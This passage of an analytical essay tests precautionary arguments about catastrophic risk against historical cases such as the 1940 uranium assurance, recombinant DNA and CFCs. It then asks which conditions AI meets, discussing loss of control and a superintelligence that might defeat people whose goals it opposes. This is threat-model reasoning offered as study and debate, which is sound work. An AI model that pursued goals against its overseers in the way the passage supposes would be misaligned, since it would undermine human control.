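Each safe dose should make the doctor a little less sure that the drug is dangerous at all, but it also makes the next dose *more* likely to be the lethal one. So the patient is wrong to relax. But if the doctor had initially thought there was only a 10% chance that any of the doses was lethal, the chance that the next one would kill would still be about 1% after five safe doses. Doctors know that almost every drug is lethal in some quantity, but whether AI has a lethal level is in dispute, so the drug example can't settle it. Alexander's point is a reason not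 to mock AI's critics for their early warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are right.

Anders Sandberg, who studied flawed safety arguments with Ord, discusses a confident assurance by *Scientific American* in *Don't Worry*. In 1940 the magazine told its readers not to fear an explosion from splitting uranium. French physicists had found that the neutrons released were too fast to split many more atoms, so the reaction died out. They warned that this might be true only of their experiment, which used a large mass of uranium under water, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general. In December 1942 a team in Chicago kept a chain reaction going by slowing the neutrons with graphite. The bombs of 1945 used materials that fast neutrons can split easily.

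Sandberg's lesson is that a failure under known conditions shows little if people can change those conditions. The failure must also be relevant to the danger. Human beings make things up and can still be dangerous, so the claim that AI will always make things up doesn't show that AI is safe. The calculation about igniting the atmosphere avoided the French team's problem because it covered every temperature a bomb could produce.

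### A repaired argument

The cases suggest a stronger argument, which keeps the missing ceiling but adds what the bare version lacks:

1. Someone has stated a mechanism for the harm, in steps that others can check.
2. People have searched for an upper bound that would keep the harm below a catastrophic level, and the search has failed.
3. Nobody could undo the harm.
4. A precaution would reduce the danger at an affordable cost, including any new dangers it creates, and people could lift it as evidence came in.
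5. Therefore people should take that precaution.

A failed search for a reassuring bound is better evidence that none exists than ignorance alone, but how much better depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose there is an even chance that such a bound exists. If a search would find an existing bound 80% of the time, its failure lowers that chance to 17%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to 47%.

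The economics paper *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives some support to the last condition, that people can lift the precaution. It models a regulator who knows less than the company it regulates and does not know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. Neither can reverse the technology once the company has scaled it up. An adjustable cap on how far the company may scale in each period gives the best worst-case guarantee. A company that scales more slowly than the cap allows does so because it may soon learn something bad, and its caution also benefits society. But the worst case here concerns the company's knowledge and motives. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful, so the result does not show how to act without one.

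The repaired argument separates the cases better than the bare one:

- **Igniting the atmosphere and colliders** fail the second condition, because physicists found bounds. The gaps in the strangelet bounds justified a more careful review, which was cheap.
- **Recombinant DNA** met all four conditions in 1974. Once tests found that the laboratory strain was harmless, it no longer did, and regulators relaxed the rules.
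- **Mirror bacteria** meet the first three. A ban on the organism itself is affordable, but nobody has specified the results that would lift it.
- **Climate change** also meets the first three, since much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Governments can adjust cuts in emissions, although people disagree about how much is affordable.
- **Modified crops, printing and electricity** fail the first, because nobody has described how they would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Their smaller harms still justified particular measures, such as insect refuges and fuses.

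These cases suggested the conditions, so the good fit is unsurprising. A new case, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is a fairer test. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists described how the gases would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed on limits that they could revise. The repaired argument supports those limits, but it would not have supported any limits before 1974.

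### Which conditions AI meets

Critics dispute several steps in MIRI's account of how people would lose control of AI. The steps are more familiar for biological weapons, and companies have tested some of them, with mixed results.

AI meets the second condition only weakly. Researchers have found no reassuring limit, but it is hard to see how they could have recognised one without knowing what level of capability is dangerous. Their failure to find one is therefore little more informative than ignorance.

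Extinction would be irreversible, and a loss of control might be too. People disagree about whether smaller, repairable failures would come first and give enough warning. Kapoor and colleagues rely heavily on society's ability to recover from such failures, while Irving expects the decisive evidence to come late.

Some precautions impose a much greater burden than others. The burden of outside testing and safeguards against weapons is small compared with the harm of a pandemic, and developers can remove them. By the count of deaths above, a 90-day wait before using a much stronger model would result in at most about 15 million deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A worldwide ban without an end date would impose a far greater burden, and its supporters would have to say what evidence would end it.

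### What a defender would answer

A defender of the bare argument could point to CFCs, which were a real danger for more than 40 years before anyone could state the mechanism. The defender would be right that people who act only on mechanisms they can describe will miss dangers nobody has thought of. But people could not have saved the ozone layer by restricting every new chemical of 1930. Measuring where the gases went would have been much cheaper and more useful. Unknown mechanisms are a good reason for monitoring and research, which is the modest conclusion the bare argument already supports.

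She might add that many well-informed people take the danger from AI seriously. That is some evidence, but it has to be weighed carefully. On the same blog, Sandberg imagines someone who thinks it practically impossible that a demon army will end the world. Many people do believe in demons, and if he moves 1% of the way towards their view, he must take the demon army about as seriously as a 1% risk. To avoid this, he has to ask what evidence the believers have, and the same question applies to people who worry about AI.

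A more modest defence is that engineers should plan for the lack of a known upper limit on AI capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, advises people to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI. Sandberg compares this to designing a cipher on the assumption that the enemy is clever and well equipped. People who design safeguards for AI should likewise assume that it may become very capable, but they should not rely on a very capable AI to supervise the others, because it may never exist. This advice seems sound, and it requires no view about how likely a catastrophe is.

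The defender's best answer is that AI, unlike printing and electricity, may be able to plan. A chess beginner cannot say which moves a grandmaster will use to beat him, but he can be confident of losing. Similarly, people might have good reason to expect a superintelligence to defeat them even if they could not describe how. A mechanism therefore need not include every step. But the beginner also knows that the grandmaster is trying to beat him. To be as confident about a superintelligence, people would need evidence that its goals conflict with theirs, and the lack of a ceiling on its abilities is not evidence about its goals.
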